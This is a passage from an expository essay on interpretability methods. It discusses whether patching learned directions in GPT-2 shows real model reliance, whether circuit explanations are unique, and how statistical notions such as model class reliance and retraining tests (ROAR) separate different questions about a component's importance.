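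The result depends on whether the researcher rescales what remains to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the supposedly illusory direction. The test can't separate the two in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden units would exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that GPT-2 allows no such rotation, because it would have to mix the activity of different components.

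Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The learned direction in the MLP block made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, while their own studies often reach about 85% on other tasks. They read 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

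Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activity that contains it. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the GPT-2 example, 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the whole would mean that the rest of the block's activity has an effect of about −55%, which patching only the direction leaves out.

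Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. The usual objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it selects directions whose effects the rest of the state would counteract if it were patched too. They trained DAS in 14 models on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. With the usual objective, patching the learned directions had a far larger effect than changing the input. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, DAS also found effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

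So a researcher who ablates or patches a learned direction should also report the effect of patching the whole component's activity. If that effect is close to zero, a large effect from the direction is poor evidence of reliance, though the comparison doesn't settle whether the direction was dormant or working against an opposing signal. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, suggest that Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues have different goals, since the latter value explanations that let people predict and control a model. A dormant path may be useful for that purpose. But a claim about reliance concerns what the model does when nobody intervenes, so the objection by Makelov and colleagues still applies to it.

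### Can the tests single out one mechanism?

More than one competing explanation may pass every test. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value is consistent with the available evidence. Méloux and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough to check every possibility, including one with two hidden layers of three units, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

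Researchers deleted every possible combination of units and connections from a network and found 85 subnetworks that still did the task perfectly. Each subnetwork could be described as a circuit of logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average. Larger networks had more possible explanations and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, but none of the networks they trained had exactly one.

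Language models are far larger and learn far more tasks, so this result might not carry over to them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2. They trained a search to find a small set of connections that does the task while all others are set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. With either set alone, GPT-2 chose the right name every time. They also found a set of three connections that does the task, and they could still find other sets that worked after excluding any one of the three.

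Chen, Jin and colleagues show that each set of connections can do the task when an optimizer has chosen it and silenced everything else. This doesn't establish their conclusion that several mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model, because an optimizer could assemble a working path that the intact model hardly uses. When they removed the first set and kept all the other connections, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although all but 96 connections of the second set were still there. So the second set isn't a ready substitute for the first, either because those 96 connections are crucial or because the rest of the model interferes with the second set.

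Two other studies differ on how much such differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different connections perform the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. If rival circuits do the same thing, a researcher can describe the function without settling on one set of parts; otherwise, the explanation depends on the analyst's choices. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some ambiguity is unavoidable because one circuit can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail.

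Once a researcher has specified the network, component, data and replacement, the loss increase Δ has one true value, and more data will give a better estimate of it. Ambiguity arises when the researcher adds "to do X" and uses Δ to choose between accounts of how the model works.

### This network, or any network that does the task

An ablation keeps the rest of the network fixed. Li and Janson require this because they want to interpret that particular model. They note that measuring a component's importance is closely related to measuring the importance of an input variable, an older problem in statistics. Statisticians working on that problem have separated several questions that the word "reliance" tends to merge.

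In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define a model's reliance on a variable by shuffling that variable's values between examples and comparing the resulting loss with the original loss. This is resample ablation applied to an input. They define model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a given type whose loss is close to the best possible. They also define algorithm reliance, which compares models trained with and without the variable.

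A model can rely completely on an input that the task doesn't require. Suppose two inputs are exact copies of each other, each with a variance of 1, and the quantity to predict equals either of them plus some noise. A model can put a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on the first input and 1 − *w* on the second, and every such model predicts equally well. Shuffling the first input raises the squared error by 2*w*². The increase is 2 for a model that uses only the first input, 0.5 for one that uses both equally, and 0 for one that uses only the second. Retraining without the first input doesn't raise the error.

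In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a retraining test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important from both the training and the test images, trains a new classifier, and measures how much accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the altered images look unlike anything the classifier has seen. Retraining removes that problem but changes what the test measures, because the new classifier can learn to use whatever information is left. In the example above, removing the first input and retraining would not lower accuracy, even if the original model used nothing else.

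| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ablate C in the trained network | How much worse does this network do without C's normal activity? |
| Restore C in a corrupted run | Is C's activity enough to bring the answer back while later parts work normally? |
| Ablate everything except C | Can C do the task alone? |
| Measure reliance across all near-optimal models | How much must, or could, a good model rely on this variable? |
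| Remove C and retrain | Can training find another way to do as well? |

Internal components are harder to compare between models than input variables. "The first input" means the same thing in every model trained on the same data, but head 7 in layer 10 may have an entirely different function in a model trained from another random starting point. To estimate something like model class reliance, a researcher would have to identify components by function, for example by finding the heads that copy names in each of several equally good models, and then ablate them. If the loss increased a lot in every model, such heads would probably be necessary for the task. If the increase ranged from zero to large, a large Δ in one model would reflect how that model happened to learn the task.
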